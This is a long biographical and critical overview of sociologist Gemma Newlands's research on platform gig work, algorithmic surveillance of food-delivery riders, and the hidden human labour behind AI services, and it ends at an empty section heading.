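# Gemma Newlands: career and research on platform work and artificial intelligence

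## Education, academic posts and early research with Christoph Lutz

Gemma Newlands is an organisational sociologist who studies how companies and other organisations arrange, supervise and reward work. Most of her research is about people who work through digital platforms or alongside artificial intelligence, particularly how companies monitor them and how much others value their work. She is Assistant Professor in the Sociology of Societal Digitalization at the University of Zurich and also a professor at its Digital Society Initiative, according to the university's profile *Gemma Newlands*.

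Newlands took a first-class degree in classics and a Master of Philosophy in Roman history at the University of Oxford, then worked with technology start-ups in London, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *BI Team*. From 2016 to 2022 she was a research assistant and doctoral researcher at the school's Nordic Centre for Internet and Society in Oslo. She returned to Oxford in September 2022 as Departmental Research Lecturer in AI and Work at the Oxford Internet Institute. The institute's profile *Dr Gemma Newlands* gives December 2025 as the end of that post and lists her as a former member of staff. She now leads a team at the University of Zurich that studies work done by people and AI in combination. Her first course there, on digital society, began in the spring semester of 2026, according to the university's *Welcome Gemma Newlands*.

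Her doctorate is from the University of Amsterdam, though she spent most of her doctoral years on BI's staff. The degree record, the University of Amsterdam's *G.E.M. Newlands, 1991*, lists two supervisors, Mark Deuze of Amsterdam and Christian Fieseler of BI, who was also the founding director of the centre where she worked. Her stated affiliation varies across her publications from the period. A 2018 paper lists her at BI. *Platform Labour and the Mobile Underclass* (2019), a conference paper with her BI colleague Christoph Lutz, lists her at Amsterdam, and by 2020 she was giving BI as her affiliation again. These changes are better read as reflecting a single arrangement, with the degree at Amsterdam and the job in Oslo, than as moves between employers.

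### Platforms, gig work and algorithmic management

A platform, in the sense that matters here, is a company's digital system that assigns work and connects workers with customers. Gig work is paid work that people get through such a system, task by task or shift by shift. Newlands led a research strand at BI on how gig workers experience recognition, and its description, BI Norwegian Business School's *Recognition, Reification, and Human Dignity in the On-Demand Economy*, gives four usual characteristics of gig work:

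- Working hours are irregular.
- Workers provide some or all of the equipment, such as the phone, the car or the bike.
- Pay is by the piece, so a courier earns per delivery and not per hour.
- A digital platform arranges the work, or helps to arrange it.

Only the last of these is new. Seamstresses who sewed at home on their own machines and were paid per garment would have been familiar with the other three. Platforms add algorithmic management, in which software does what managers do. In food delivery, for instance, software can choose a courier for an order, track the courier's phone, time the trip and collect the customer's rating without a supervisor ever having to speak to the courier.

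According to the BI description, researchers had neglected the resulting loss of human contact, which might do harm in three ways. Managers who rely on tracking data may know little about the physical experience of the job, and end up managing the worker's data instead of the worker. Feedback is automated, and with the middle managers gone, workers have few people to whom they can bring grievances or ambitions. Customers may not know whether a person or an AI system did the work. Digital contact can also strengthen some ties, according to the description, because workers use social media to share knowledge and form communities.

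Newlands continued to explore these concerns in her later publications. She studied monitoring and recognition among food-delivery riders, beginning with *Algorithmic surveillance in the gig economy* (2021), an early version of which won a best student paper award at the International Communication Association's 2019 conference. She addressed the confusion between human and machine work in a separate paper on the hidden labour behind AI services.

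### The Norwegian project and the thesis

The strand on recognition was part of a larger project, "Future Ways of Working in the Digital Economy", which Fieseler led. He had a doctorate in management and economics from the University of St. Gallen and had joined BI Norwegian Business School in 2014. Lutz, who led another strand, also had a doctorate from St. Gallen. His background was in sociology, economics and media science, and he worked on digital inequality, privacy and trust. According to BI's *Million dollar funding for BI research project* (2018), the project received 19.5 million Norwegian kroner through a scheme in which the Research Council of Norway and the host institution each pay half. Copenhagen Business School, a partner in the project, dates it from January 2019 to April 2022 in its record *Future Ways of Working in the Digital Economy*.

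BI Norwegian Business School's *Future Ways of Working in the Digital Economy* describes the project's three levels of research. The researchers were to map the digital economy at the macro level, examine platforms and other institutions at the meso level, and study the skills, identity and status of individual workers at the micro level.

Newlands used the same three levels in her thesis, *In the eye of the beholder*, for which Amsterdam awarded the doctorate on 22 June 2023. The 200-page thesis consists of six self-standing articles. For the micro level, she interviewed food-delivery couriers in Norway and Sweden about recognition at work and how employable they thought they were. For the meso level, she examined how companies that depend on digitally mediated labour monitor, measure and advertise it. For the macro level, where the project mapped labour markets, she measured public opinion,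 asking how much prestige and social value people attach to a long list of occupations, including those of the digital economy.

The title fits this design because Newlands studies how others evaluate work, and the evaluators change from level to level. That makes the thesis more than a collection of papers on gig work, but it also means the evidence varies widely, from interviews with couriers to a large quantitative study.

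### Collective action in the sharing economy

Her first publications with Lutz and Fieseler came out of an earlier, EU-funded project on participation, privacy and power in the sharing economy, which consists of platforms where private individuals, called providers, offer a room, a car seat or their own labour. The three reported their first survey results in *Power in the Sharing Economy* (2017). Most participants did not want to abolish ratings and reviews, and users had low expectations that a platform would act on their concerns.

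Newlands, Lutz and Fieseler (2018) asked in *Collective Action and Provider Classification in the Sharing Economy* whether providers wanted to organise, which might achieve more than individual complaints. Much of the earlier discussion had assumed that providers were a single workforce with shared interests. There was also a legal obstacle, because platforms generally treated providers as independent contractors, and EU competition policy at the time regarded the self-employed as small businesses, which could not bargain collectively.

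The authors surveyed 6,111 people aged 18 to 65 online in twelve European countries in June and July 2017. Of these, 556 counted as providers, but the authors excluded 170 who had named services that did not fit the definition, such as eBay or Facebook, leaving 386. On a five-point scale, these providers rated whether they should have a trade union (average 2.91), whether organising was easy (3.11) and whether they used online communities to connect with one another (2.89). Asked how platforms should class them, 68.4% chose "independent contractors" over "employees". The authors then used cluster analysis, which sorts respondents with similar answers into groups, and settled on five groups.

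| Group | Share of providers | Preferred status | Support for collective action | More common in this group than in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate employment advocates | 24.9% | Employee | Medium | Younger people, men, Uber drivers |
| Activist employment advocates | 6.7% | Employee | Very high | Young and very frequent providers who rely on the income, Uber drivers |
| Independent collectivists | 16.6% | Contractor | High | Men, Airbnb hosts, people supplementing a main income |
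| Independent individualists | 31.6% | Contractor | Medium to low | Older people, women, occasional drivers for the car-pooling service BlaBlaCar |
| Independent opponents | 20.2% | Contractor | Very low | Older and infrequent providers on Airbnb or small platforms |

The perfect split on preferred status is partly due to the method. Respondents could give only two answers to that question, so once the authors had put all four questions on a common scale, a disagreement about status weighed as much as a gap of more than two points on any of the others. The diversity of opinion is still real and appears in the raw answers too, where 29.5% agreed that providers should have a union, 32.9% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

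The authors conclude that structural factors affect which group a provider ends up in more than demographic ones do. How often people provided, and whether they depended on the income, separated the groups strongly, while gender, education, household income and political views did not. The conclusion is broadly right, but the evidence for it is limited. Age separated the groups slightly better than whether providers offered labour or an asset, which one would expect to be the most important structural factor. Using all the background variables together, the authors could place 40.5% of providers in the correct group, compared with 31.6% if they had always guessed the largest group.

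The bigger limitation is that only 52 of the 386 respondents mainly offered labour, and only 33 called the platform their main source of income. The rest were mostly people offering a spare room or an empty car seat, so it is not surprising that many of them did not want to be employees. Newlands and colleagues expected that a survey worded around the gig economy would have reached more people selling labour.

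### Crowdworkers in India and the United States

Newlands and Lutz studied crowdworkers in *Crowdwork and the Mobile Underclass*, published in 2020. Crowdworkers do small online jobs, such as tagging images, sorting data or filling in academic surveys, for many clients and without an employment contract. Advocates had praised this work as a route to economic development, because anyone with a computer or a phone could supposedly do it at any time and from anywhere. Newlands and Lutz tested that claim by surveying 606 crowdworkers in India and the United States, focusing on the devices and internet connections the work requires.

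They found that the design of the tasks often removes the promised flexibility. Some clients forbid mobile phones, which shuts out people whose only computer is their phone. One American respondent complained that using a phone usually makes no difference to the work. Slow connections and poor equipment were a particular problem in India, where one respondent had missed good tasks on an old connection and so bought a faster one. In *Rich get richer also in the platform economy*, Lutz (2020) describes the result as a loop in which workers with some money get more and better-paid tasks, spend part of their earnings on better equipment and become more productive, while poorer workers struggle to benefit at all.

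Newlands and Lutz propose different remedies for each country. In India, platforms and clients could subsidise data plans or provide places to work. In the United States, they could design tasks and interfaces that suit phones, so that workers can combine devices.

The Indian respondent's account of the purchase describes one cycle of this loop. Showing that the gap widens over time would require measuring the same workers repeatedly. The survey also covered people already doing crowdwork, who had got past the barriers to entry, so it probably understates how many people those barriers exclude.

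### Privacy under pandemic conditions

In 2020 Newlands and Lutz turned to data protection, working with four specialists in law and privacy. One of them, Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, was then at the Zurich initiative that Newlands later joined. *Innovation under pressure* (Newlands, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to privacy when governments and companies introduce technology in a hurry, and whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, slows them down. The paper draws on two cases and a reading of the law, not on survey data.

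Contact-tracing apps were their example of "rushed deployment", the fast release of something new. How much the authorities could learn depended on an app's technical design. In one design, a person who tested positive uploaded a list of every phone that theirs had been near. In a rival design, DP-3T, the phone sent out only a representation of its own identifiers, and other phones checked for a match themselves. Norway released its app, Smittestopp, quickly, and the national data protection authority soon temporarily banned it. The video service Zoom was their example of "rushed adoption", the sudden mass use of something that already existed. Hosts could see participants' location data and device information, and until late March 2020 the software sent data to Facebook. Zoom revised its privacy policy after heavy criticism.

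The authors found that the GDPR does not stop a company from launching first and fixing the privacy problems later, though it risks fines or a ban. They also found no clear exception for emergencies and suggested one modelled on the law's existing exemption for research, along with impact assessments that could weigh public health against privacy.

Newlands and colleagues concluded that in all their examples privacy was the core value to protect, whatever the benefit to public health. The Norwegian ban supports this, but the Zoom example does not, because by their own account Zoom grew enormously in a very short time with poor privacy and improved it only afterwards.

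The article's discussion of working from home is the part closest to Newlands's main subject. Sales of monitoring software had risen, and one product, Sneek, photographed employees through their webcams every five minutes. Institutions that introduced new tools in a hurry typically asked staff or students for consent. Newlands and her co-authors doubted that such consent was always valid, because European law requires whoever collects the data to show that a person could have refused without negative consequences.

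## Studies of food-delivery riders: surveillance, recognition and job prospects

Newlands uses the term algorithmic surveillance for workplace monitoring in which software, not a person, is the observer. Food-delivery riders can be monitored this way, whereas someone still has to look at webcam photographs of people working from home. Her article on the subject, *Algorithmic surveillance in the gig economy*, appeared online in *Organization Studies* in July 2020 and in print in May 2021. The 2019 conference version won the student paper prize and an award for its presentation.

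Researchers had traditionally assumed that workplace surveillance involved an observer and a person being observed. Newlands asked what changes when software replaces the observer and may also make the decisions. A supervisor outside a restaurant can see that it is raining, that the kitchen is behind and that the rider has a limp, but may still treat the rider unfairly. Software has only the data that phones, restaurants and customers send.

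### Lefebvre's three kinds of space

To describe what goes missing, Newlands turned to Henri Lefebvre, a French philosopher who argued in *La Production de l'espace* (1974) that space is not an empty container. People produce it through their social relations, and Lefebvre distinguished three sides of it:

- Conceived space is space as planners, architects and other professionals represent it, for instance in maps and models.
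- Perceived space is the physical arrangement of places, together with the daily routines in which people use them.
- Lived space is space as a person experiences it, with the symbols, memories and feelings that go with it.

One place can have all three kinds of space. For example, a traffic engineer's drawing of a junction is conceived space, the kerbs and the morning queue of cars are perceived space, and a cyclist's dread of the corner where a lorry once nearly hit her is lived space.

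Newlands argues that delivery platforms rely on conceived space and neglect the other two. A platform captures data, such as positions and times, and builds from them a virtual picture of the city and its riders. Its software uses this picture to assign orders and register delays, so anything missing from the data cannot affect the result. The rider, meanwhile, has to make the actual delivery match the picture while cycling through weather and traffic. The company can run the whole operation while knowing very little about the work, a concern that motivated Newlands's part of the Norwegian project.

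The argument also concerns power, because the company draws the map that riders have to work within and can change it. Newlands also considers how riders can resist. The company's power depends on data, which makes it vulnerable to anyone who can alter that data.

A single delivery shows how the three spaces differ. *Workers’ Health under Algorithmic Management* describes the usual sequence. A customer orders, and the software picks a signed-in worker based on the worker's location relative to the restaurant and the customer. The app directs the worker to the restaurant and then to the customer's address. Accepting or rejecting the job is generally the worker's only contact with the company. The table follows an imaginary rider through this sequence in Oslo on a January evening.

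| Stage | Conceived space (the platform's data) | Perceived space (streets and routines) | Lived space (the rider's experience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The rider is the closest one available, 900 metres from the restaurant | A railway line lies in between, and the bridge adds a kilometre | The rider has crossed that bridge four times tonight and is tired |
| Pick-up | The food is ready, and the rider's position does not change for ten minutes | The kitchen is behind, and the rider waits by the door | Standing in wet clothes among the diners is embarrassing |
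| Ride | 2.5 kilometres, with a predicted time of nine minutes | The route goes uphill on ice | The rider fell on this hill last week and is afraid of it |
| Hand-over | Delivery complete, fourteen minutes late | The entrance is at the back and the bell does not work | The customer's irritation feels unfair |

The platform records one late delivery. Even if all its location and time data are correct, it would be wrong to conclude that the rider was slow. If late deliveries lower a rider's statistics, and those statistics affect who gets the best shifts, the mistake will also cost the rider money.

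*Invisible burdens of platform work*, a study of riders in urban India, describes a similar problem at the pick-up stage. One rider described restaurants that were running late while the app showed the food as ready, because restaurant staff had entered false updates. Customers then scolded the riders for wasting time. A platform's data can therefore be wrong because of what someone else entered, and the rider has to face the customer's complaint.

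Data can also lose their context in online work. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, argue that this loss shapes whether online crowdworkers comply with surveillance, alter it or resist it. This raises a doubt about how much Newlands needs Lefebvre's theory of space, because her more general point, that software handles work as data without the circumstances, would stand without it. The theory is most useful in delivery, where the company designs the territory as well as the tasks.

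### What riders in Germany did with the map

Newlands's article is conceptual, so it cannot show how often a platform's picture is wrong or how much the errors matter. Heiland's *Controlling space, controlling labour* (2021) comes closest to a test. Between February and October 2018, Heiland interviewed 35 couriers in seven German cities. He also followed riders' online chats and spent more than 500 hours accompanying couriers or working as one. His study covered Foodora, which employed its riders, and Deliveroo, which treated them as self-employed.

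Much of what Heiland found fits Newlands's account. Both companies divided cities into delivery zones named after real districts, but the zones' boundaries did not match the districts'. The companies never gave riders a map of the zones and kept moving the boundaries without telling anyone. Riders noticed only when orders began to take them farther out. On one of Heiland's own shifts, the app warned him when he was more than two kilometres outside his zone and logged him out a kilometre later. He had to ride five kilometres back to the centre before he could log in again.

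However, riders chose their own routes, and for this the companies depended on the knowledge that Newlands describes them as neglecting. One rider remarked in a chat that following the app's map would delay every order by five minutes. A company that leaves the route to the rider benefits from local knowledge without having to collect it. "Neglect" is not quite the right word, because the platforms left perceived space to the riders since this was cheaper and faster.

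Some riders also exploited the companies' reliance on data by sending the app a false position. Those at Foodora, who earned an hourly wage, did this to get fewer orders, while those at Deliveroo did it to get more. In the summer of 2018, both companies made this much harder. Heiland concludes that riders have limited agency but can occasionally undermine the platforms' control of space. *Strategies and tactics in platform urbanism*, which applies Lefebvre to quick-delivery platforms in Berlin and Barcelona, similarly describes how platforms make spatial relations uniform and how workers resist and negotiate.

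Another of Heiland's cases is harder to explain as neglect. Riders had to begin their shifts in fixed starting areas, where they met one another. In spring 2017, some of them wanted to elect a works council, which represents employees within a German company, and they used the starting area to recruit colleagues. According to one rider, the company then quietly widened the area from a radius of 300 metres to almost anywhere, and colleagues became hard to find. If that account is right, the company understood well what the starting area had come to mean to its riders.

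### The Foodora interviews in Norway and Sweden

Newlands also did her own fieldwork at Foodora. She interviewed 41 people in Norway and Sweden in two waves, in 2019 and 2019/20. Of these, 28 were riders and 13 were Rider Captains, who had some responsibility for other riders. Thirty-seven of the 41 were migrants and 38 were men. Two articles, one on recognition and one on job prospects, draw on these same interviews, so their findings do not independently confirm each other.

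Most of the interviewees were employees, and Newlands treats them as a best case. If employees in Scandinavia struggle to gain recognition, contractors in countries with weaker protection are likely to struggle more. The region has a reputation for good jobs, but Oppegaard, Alfonsson and colleagues (2025) found in *Trajectories of Platform-mediated Gig Work in Nordic Taxi and Food Delivery Industries* that gig platforms established themselves on the fringes of the Nordic labour market.

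The reasoning works for recognition but less well for surveillance, because employment may bring a rider closer control as well as more security. Heiland reports that in Germany, Deliveroo and Foodora both told riders without an order to return to the centre of the zone. This was only a recommendation for Deliveroo's freelancers, but Foodora's employees were instructed to do it, and the company could check their location to see whether they had obeyed. One Foodora employee took a roundabout way back and received a message asking where he was going.

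### Recognition from people and from software

Newlands took her idea of recognition from the German philosopher Axel Honneth. In his theory, recognition is other people's affirmation of a person's rights, abilities and worth, and people need it to develop a healthy relation to themselves. He distinguishes three forms. Care from family and friends gives a person self-confidence. Equal rights give self-respect, because they mark the person as someone whose claims count. Esteem for what a person contributes gives self-esteem. In his view, withholding recognition injures people, and such injuries are a source of social conflict.

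Paid work mostly affects rights and esteem. Employment law determines what a worker can claim, and a job gives many adults a way to do something that others can value. Honneth, following Hegel, thinks of recognition as mutual, so praise helps only if it comes from someone whose judgement the worker respects in turn. This makes recognition harder to get for a rider whose work only the software tracks from start to finish.

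BI Norwegian Business School's plan for the research asked how workers experience recognition through a platform, how they experience it from non-human agents, and what happens when they cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person. Newlands gave her answers in *Anthropotropism*, which the journal *Sociology* published in 2022. No rider she interviewed saw the algorithm as the boss. Automated praise felt impersonal to them. Even the chat with dispatch, the office that deals with deliveries during a shift, was an uncertain source of human contact, because automated messages appeared there alongside messages from people. (Newlands's work on AI impersonation deals with the reverse confusion, in which customers take human work for a machine's.)

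Riders turned to the Rider Captains instead. Newlands calls this anthropotropism, meaning workers turning to human contacts in an organisation that deals with them through software. The word combines the Greek for "human" and "turning" and is modelled on heliotropism, the turning of a plant towards the sun.

In the surveillance article, software observes riders and may also make decisions about them. This is compatible with the finding about the boss if riders distinguish between having power over them and having authority. Heiland cites an earlier survey in which 90 percent of the German riders questioned felt at the mercy of technology, but a rider can feel that way without thinking of the technology as a boss.

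It is less clear why riders turned to Rider Captains. Newlands interprets this as a search for recognition, but riders may also have gone to a Captain because the app could not correct a mistake or explain a rule. The finding on praise is open to a similar doubt, since a form letter from a human manager would probably feel impersonal too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to study riders whose practical problems the software solved promptly and see whether they still sought out a person.

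Newlands's sample also matters here. She recruited interviewees mainly through social media, which is more likely to reach riders who already look for company online. Nearly a third of the interviewees were Rider Captains, who had reason to think their own role was important, and all the interviewees worked for a company that had Rider Captains. On a platform without that role, riders might want human contact just as much but have only other riders to turn to.

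The EU's Platform Work Directive now provides for rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law, as Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026).

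### How migrant riders saw their job prospects

Newlands used the interviews with the 37 migrants for *This isn't forever for me* (2022), an article about perceived employability, a person's own estimate of their chances of finding work. New migrants' estimates are lower because they know less about the local job market, their qualifications do not fully carry over and they may not speak the language. Gig work has therefore become a common first job for them. Almost everyone in it expects to leave soon.

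Getting the job did little for the riders' confidence, because they did not see it as a sign of how employable they were locally. This is understandable, since an offer is much less encouraging when the job is known as the one newcomers get than when the employer seems to have chosen the applicant over others.

The riders' expectation of leaving affected how they coped with the work's physical and emotional demands and the strain it put on their sense of who they were. An engineer who delivers pizza for a winter can still think of herself as an engineer, but this becomes harder after three years.

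Riders also believed that discrimination was widespread in the local labour market, which made them rethink their employability. Better skills would help them only as far as employers were willing to consider them. They didn't expect their experience at Foodora to help either, because they thought future employers would disregard it or take it as a bad sign about their skills and their integration into the labour market.

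The riders could put up with the job because it was temporary, but they suspected that staying in it might make a better one harder to get. Newlands's interviews are good evidence of these perceptions, but they do not show whether courier work really is a dead end. Finding that out would require following riders for several years, asking employers how they view courier work on a CV, and tracing former riders, because interviews with people still at Foodora miss those who had already found something better.

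Only 28 of the 41 interviewees were ordinary riders, so at least nine of the 37 migrants must have been Rider Captains. The near-universal expectation of leaving is more striking because Rider Captains had already moved up a step inside Foodora and would be the most likely to see a future in the work. However, Newlands held the interviews in English, so migrants who spoke neither English nor the local language could not take part. Their prospects were probably worse than those she recorded.

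Gig workers elsewhere in Sweden have been more hopeful. Stockholm University's *New publication explores employed gig work and its role in building sustainable* describes interviews with people whose formal employers were umbrella companies, an arrangement known in Swedish as self-employment through an employer. They could build meaningful and sustainable careers and valued the flexibility, but saw the arrangement's limits. They had taken up gig work to try something new when their standard careers no longer seemed sustainable, whereas many of the migrant Foodora riders were still trying to get into a career.

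After five years of research on food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, van Doorn (2024) asked in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* what researchers miss when they treat algorithmic management as the main source of subordination and insecurity. He argued that they should examine how gig workers manage risk. His objection partly applies to Newlands's surveillance article, which traces nearly everything to the platform's data, but it applies much less to her study of job prospects. The riders' difficulties in that study began with language, foreign qualifications and discrimination, and correcting the errors in Foodora's map would not have removed them.

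## The human work hidden behind AI services

Unlike Foodora customers, who could see who brought their food, people using an AI service may not know that a person was involved. In 2019 Newlands began giving talks about the workers behind AI impersonation, in which people secretly do work that customers believe a machine does. She called it "pseudo-AI", a term the press already used. *The Rise of 'Pseudo-AI'*, a news item from the US Social Science Research Council, summarises a Guardian article in which Olivia Solon reported that some start-ups had found it cheaper to have people imitate AI than to build it.

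Newlands spoke to human-resources researchers in the Netherlands in June 2019 (*Guest Talk at the University of Twente*) and gave a paper in New Orleans that September. Her abstract, in *Presentation at the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) Annual Meeting* (2019), begins with the old fear that machines will take people's jobs. Newlands replied that many "AI" services secretly depended on people, who had in effect taken the machines' jobs. These workers, usually in remote call centres, either carried out tasks that the company described as automatic or talked to users while pretending to be the AI, the reverse of a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person.

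Some discussions equated pseudo-AI with the "Wizard of Oz technique", a research method in which a hidden person operates a prototype that test users believe is automatic. Newlands thought the comparison played down the consequences for workers. Her objection was reasonable, since researchers normally explain the deception after the experiment, while a call-centre worker may have to keep it up for as long as the job lasts. Workers also lose recognition, because a customer who thinks she is thanking a program gives no credit to the person who helped her.

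Newlands planned to examine how workers resist, for instance by "breaking" the façade and telling users that they are human. The abstract contains no findings on this. The gig workers she interviewed for her thesis were food-delivery riders, whose customers know they are human.

### Preparing data, checking outputs and impersonating AI

Newlands widened the subject in *Lifting the curtain* (2021), a *Big Data & Society* article about human labour in AI-as-a-Service. Vendors of these services sell AI capabilities on demand, usually over the cloud. A bank that wants transcripts of its phone calls, for example, can rent speech recognition without hiring engineers or collecting training data. Major vendors include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?*, BI Norwegian Business School's January 2022 interview with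 Newlands. Different organisations may develop, train and deploy a service, so a client often cannot tell how much human work went into it.

In the interview, Newlands divided this work into preparation, verification and impersonation. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville introduced these labels in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020), published in the same journal a year before her article. Their research in France in 2017 and 2018 used 908 questionnaires from workers on the platform Foule Factory, interviews with workers and companies, and the platforms' marketing.

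- In AI preparation, people make or label the data from which a system learns. Workers recorded themselves asking about the weather in several different ways, or drew circles around tomatoes in photographs of salads.
- In AI verification, people check and correct what a working system has produced. Three African workers, for example, did this for French clients with text that software had extracted from scanned documents.
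- In AI impersonation, people do what the system is supposed to do. Google Duplex, an assistant that telephones restaurants to book tables, left up to a quarter of its calls to people as of May 2019.

The human work behind an AI service can change from impersonation to verification. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, spent eight months answering customers' emails themselves because they had not yet written the software. Later the software got about 80% of the work right, but an operator still approved every reply before it went out. A customer reading the emails might not have noticed the change.

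### When vendors have to lift the curtain

Newlands argues in *Lifting the curtain* that information about the human labour behind AI services is a valuable secret, which vendors disclose according to their commercial interests. Vendors regularly keep their own paid workers "backstage", which makes the service look more automatic than it is. But when a vendor needs unpaid help from the client, it has to reveal the work to the people who will do it.

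Reviewing recordings from voice assistants is an example of work that can stay backstage. Newlands pointed out in the interview that contractors listen to conversations from Amazon Echo and Google Home to check how well the AI performs. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed one such worker, J., who spent six months on the French version of a large company's assistant. She listened to clips that usually lasted 3 to 15 seconds, corrected the automatic transcripts and tagged background sounds that might explain the errors. Customers did not have to do anything for this review, so the company had no practical need to mention J. It also had a good reason not to, since customers might object to a stranger listening. The public protested when newspapers revealed the practice in spring 2019.

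A chatbot that needs training on the client's own business is different. A housing association, for example, might rent one to answer tenants' questions. The vendor's general system can recognise a request for a repair, but it has not been trained on local details, such as which estate tenants call "the Towers", or which contractor repairs lifts and which repairs boilers. The association's staff have to collect old enquiries, write correct answers, test the chatbot and fix its mistakes. The association pays their salaries, so the vendor gets their labour for free. But the vendor's salesperson has promised that AI will save staff time, and its trainer then has to ask staff for their time and explain that the chatbot will fail without them. Newlands calls this paradoxical, because the vendor has to keep up the hype about AI while stressing its mundane limitations.

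The argument is persuasive because it explains disclosure by what vendors need, without assuming that some are more honest than others. It also implies that vendors would stop disclosing if they could get the client's knowledge without asking. *Economic sovereignty and the question of post deployment training*, from the Institute for the Future of Work, gives some reason to expect this. It warns that UK firms are often not sufficiently aware of how valuable their know-how is or how others use it. If a vendor can train its system on the corrections that employees make in their ordinary work, it no longer has to disclose the human work behind its service.

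Work that the vendor reveals to a client's staff can also remain hidden from others in the same organisation. Shane Lee, a staff member at the University of Technology Sydney, documented an initiative there to build a chatbot and the workarounds needed to make it function. He called this invisible labour, although it took place inside the organisation that wanted the chatbot.

### Newlands on hype, pay and accountability

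The 2022 interview is Newlands's most accessible public statement on the subject, although BI Norwegian Business School paraphrased much of it. According to the paraphrase, vendors promote the idea that AI can mimic and surpass human intelligence, which fits the hype about cutting labour costs. It also says they hide the human effort to attract funding and avoid uncomfortable questions about privacy and ethics. Quoted directly, Newlands said that data work is usually poorly paid and done in low-income countries, and that its invisibility blurs recognition of "human and technical achievement".

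The interview treats secrecy as a problem for users, who lose transparency and accountability, and for workers, whose prestige, pay and recognition may suffer. Secrecy could also hurt vendors if customers are dissatisfied or consumer protection agencies take an interest. Newlands does not appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI.

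More openness would not necessarily help users and workers equally. If customers are told that contractors may hear their recordings, they can consider this before buying the device, but telling them does not alone raise the contractors' pay.

### How common is concealment?

Newlands built her argument on existing literature and case studies, so it explains why vendors hide labour but cannot show how many do. Such cases tend to come to light through scandals, and a company that openly describes its human operators is unlikely to cause one. The best-known figure does not show how common the practice is either. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched their claims in about 60%. Some of the others may have used ordinary software and called it AI, while others may have had people pretending to be AI.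 Tubaro and colleagues describe a luxury travel start-up that did the latter, sending all its work to Madagascar.

More recent evidence shows that the largest companies are still secretive about which firms do their data work. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the research organisation SOMO, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outside companies for this work. She had to assemble the list from media reports, union statements and company publications, so it is probably incomplete. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used.

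Workers often do not know whom they are working for either. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation in which Kenyan workers for the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a major supplier of training data. Newlands was mainly concerned with what vendors hide from clients and users, but workers will find it hard to complain to a final customer they do not know.

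However, some companies advertise their human labour. Lionbridge sold "Machine intelligence, powered by humans", and Amazon's cloud business offers its customers round-the-clock access to more than 500,000 contractors. These workers are just as invisible to the eventual user as J. was. They are advertised because a company developing AI wants to know that capable people labelled its data, whereas a person talking to a chatbot doesn't expect people to be involved. Newlands's rule that vendors hide what they can therefore fits finished AI services better than it fits the market for training data.

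Even when companies advertise their workers, they say little about working conditions. Silva reports that Amazon screens the labour vendors in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but she found no indication that it screens for workers' rights.

Some workers have obtained the information themselves. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes four cases in which workers recovered employment documents using the GDPR, which lets people request the data an organisation holds on them. The workers lived in countries with weak data protection, but could invoke European law because their employers' data processing involved transfers to Europe. In 2019 Newlands had imagined workers breaking the façade in conversations with users, but documents from the employer are harder to dismiss than what a worker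 says in a conversation.

### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

Newlands's remark about low pay still holds for much of the industry. The research project Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 companies on Silva's list, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen, one of the suppliers, replied that it has since introduced rates at or above the local minimum. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Fairwork researchers described a man who works more than 45 hours a week to support a family of four. His salary lasts at most two weeks each month, and he borrows from moneylenders to cover the rest. Fairwork also found that conditions can improve. Its report on Sama, a data-annotation company, describes changes the company made after working with the project.

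According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study carried out with a union of African data workers, the workers object to their conditions and want recognition for a skilled occupation, but do not necessarily want the work to disappear.

Data work now employs many professionals in rich countries, including people who have lost other jobs, but much of it is still secret. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, an American start-up, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each on average. That is far from the pennies people once earned for tagging a picture, but the average doesn't show the days without work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a former content marketer called Katya who had been on a well-paid Mercor project for two days when the company suspended it.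 Managers never told her whose AI she was training. A South African worker told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that she spends much of her day refreshing her screen, and that workers had to post an elephant emoji quickly to get onto one project.

### What AI now does itself

Tubaro and colleagues predicted that AI would keep needing human labour even as individual tasks disappeared. In one example from their study, computers had already become good at telling a dog from another animal, so clients wanted people for finer work, such as marking exactly which pixels in a street scene belong to which object.

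An AI model can run the code it writes and learn from whether it works, so for that check it does not need a person to grade each attempt. No such test exists for an advertisement or a financial analysis, and according to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work. Katya moved from content marketing, much of which AI had automated, to a job writing sample questions, ideal answers and the standards for judging them. Companies also use AI to generate synthetic training data, but GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) reports that people still have to validate and refine it.

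Impersonation should be the easiest kind of hidden work to replace, because current chatbots can write the scheduling emails that Julie Desk's founders once wrote by hand. A start-up that can cheaply rent a capable model has much less reason to hide a call centre behind its product. Still, the practice may not have disappeared. brennan.day's *Are NSFW AI companions actually just exploited workers in developing countries* summarises the testimony of Michael Geoffery Asia, a Kenyan who labelled data for Sama, could barely live on the pay and took a second job in "chat moderation", where he describes being the human labour behind "AI" companions. One man's account cannot show how widespread the practice is, but it is evidence from an impersonator, which Newlands's 2019 abstract lacked.

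## How people rank digital jobs and judge workers who use AI
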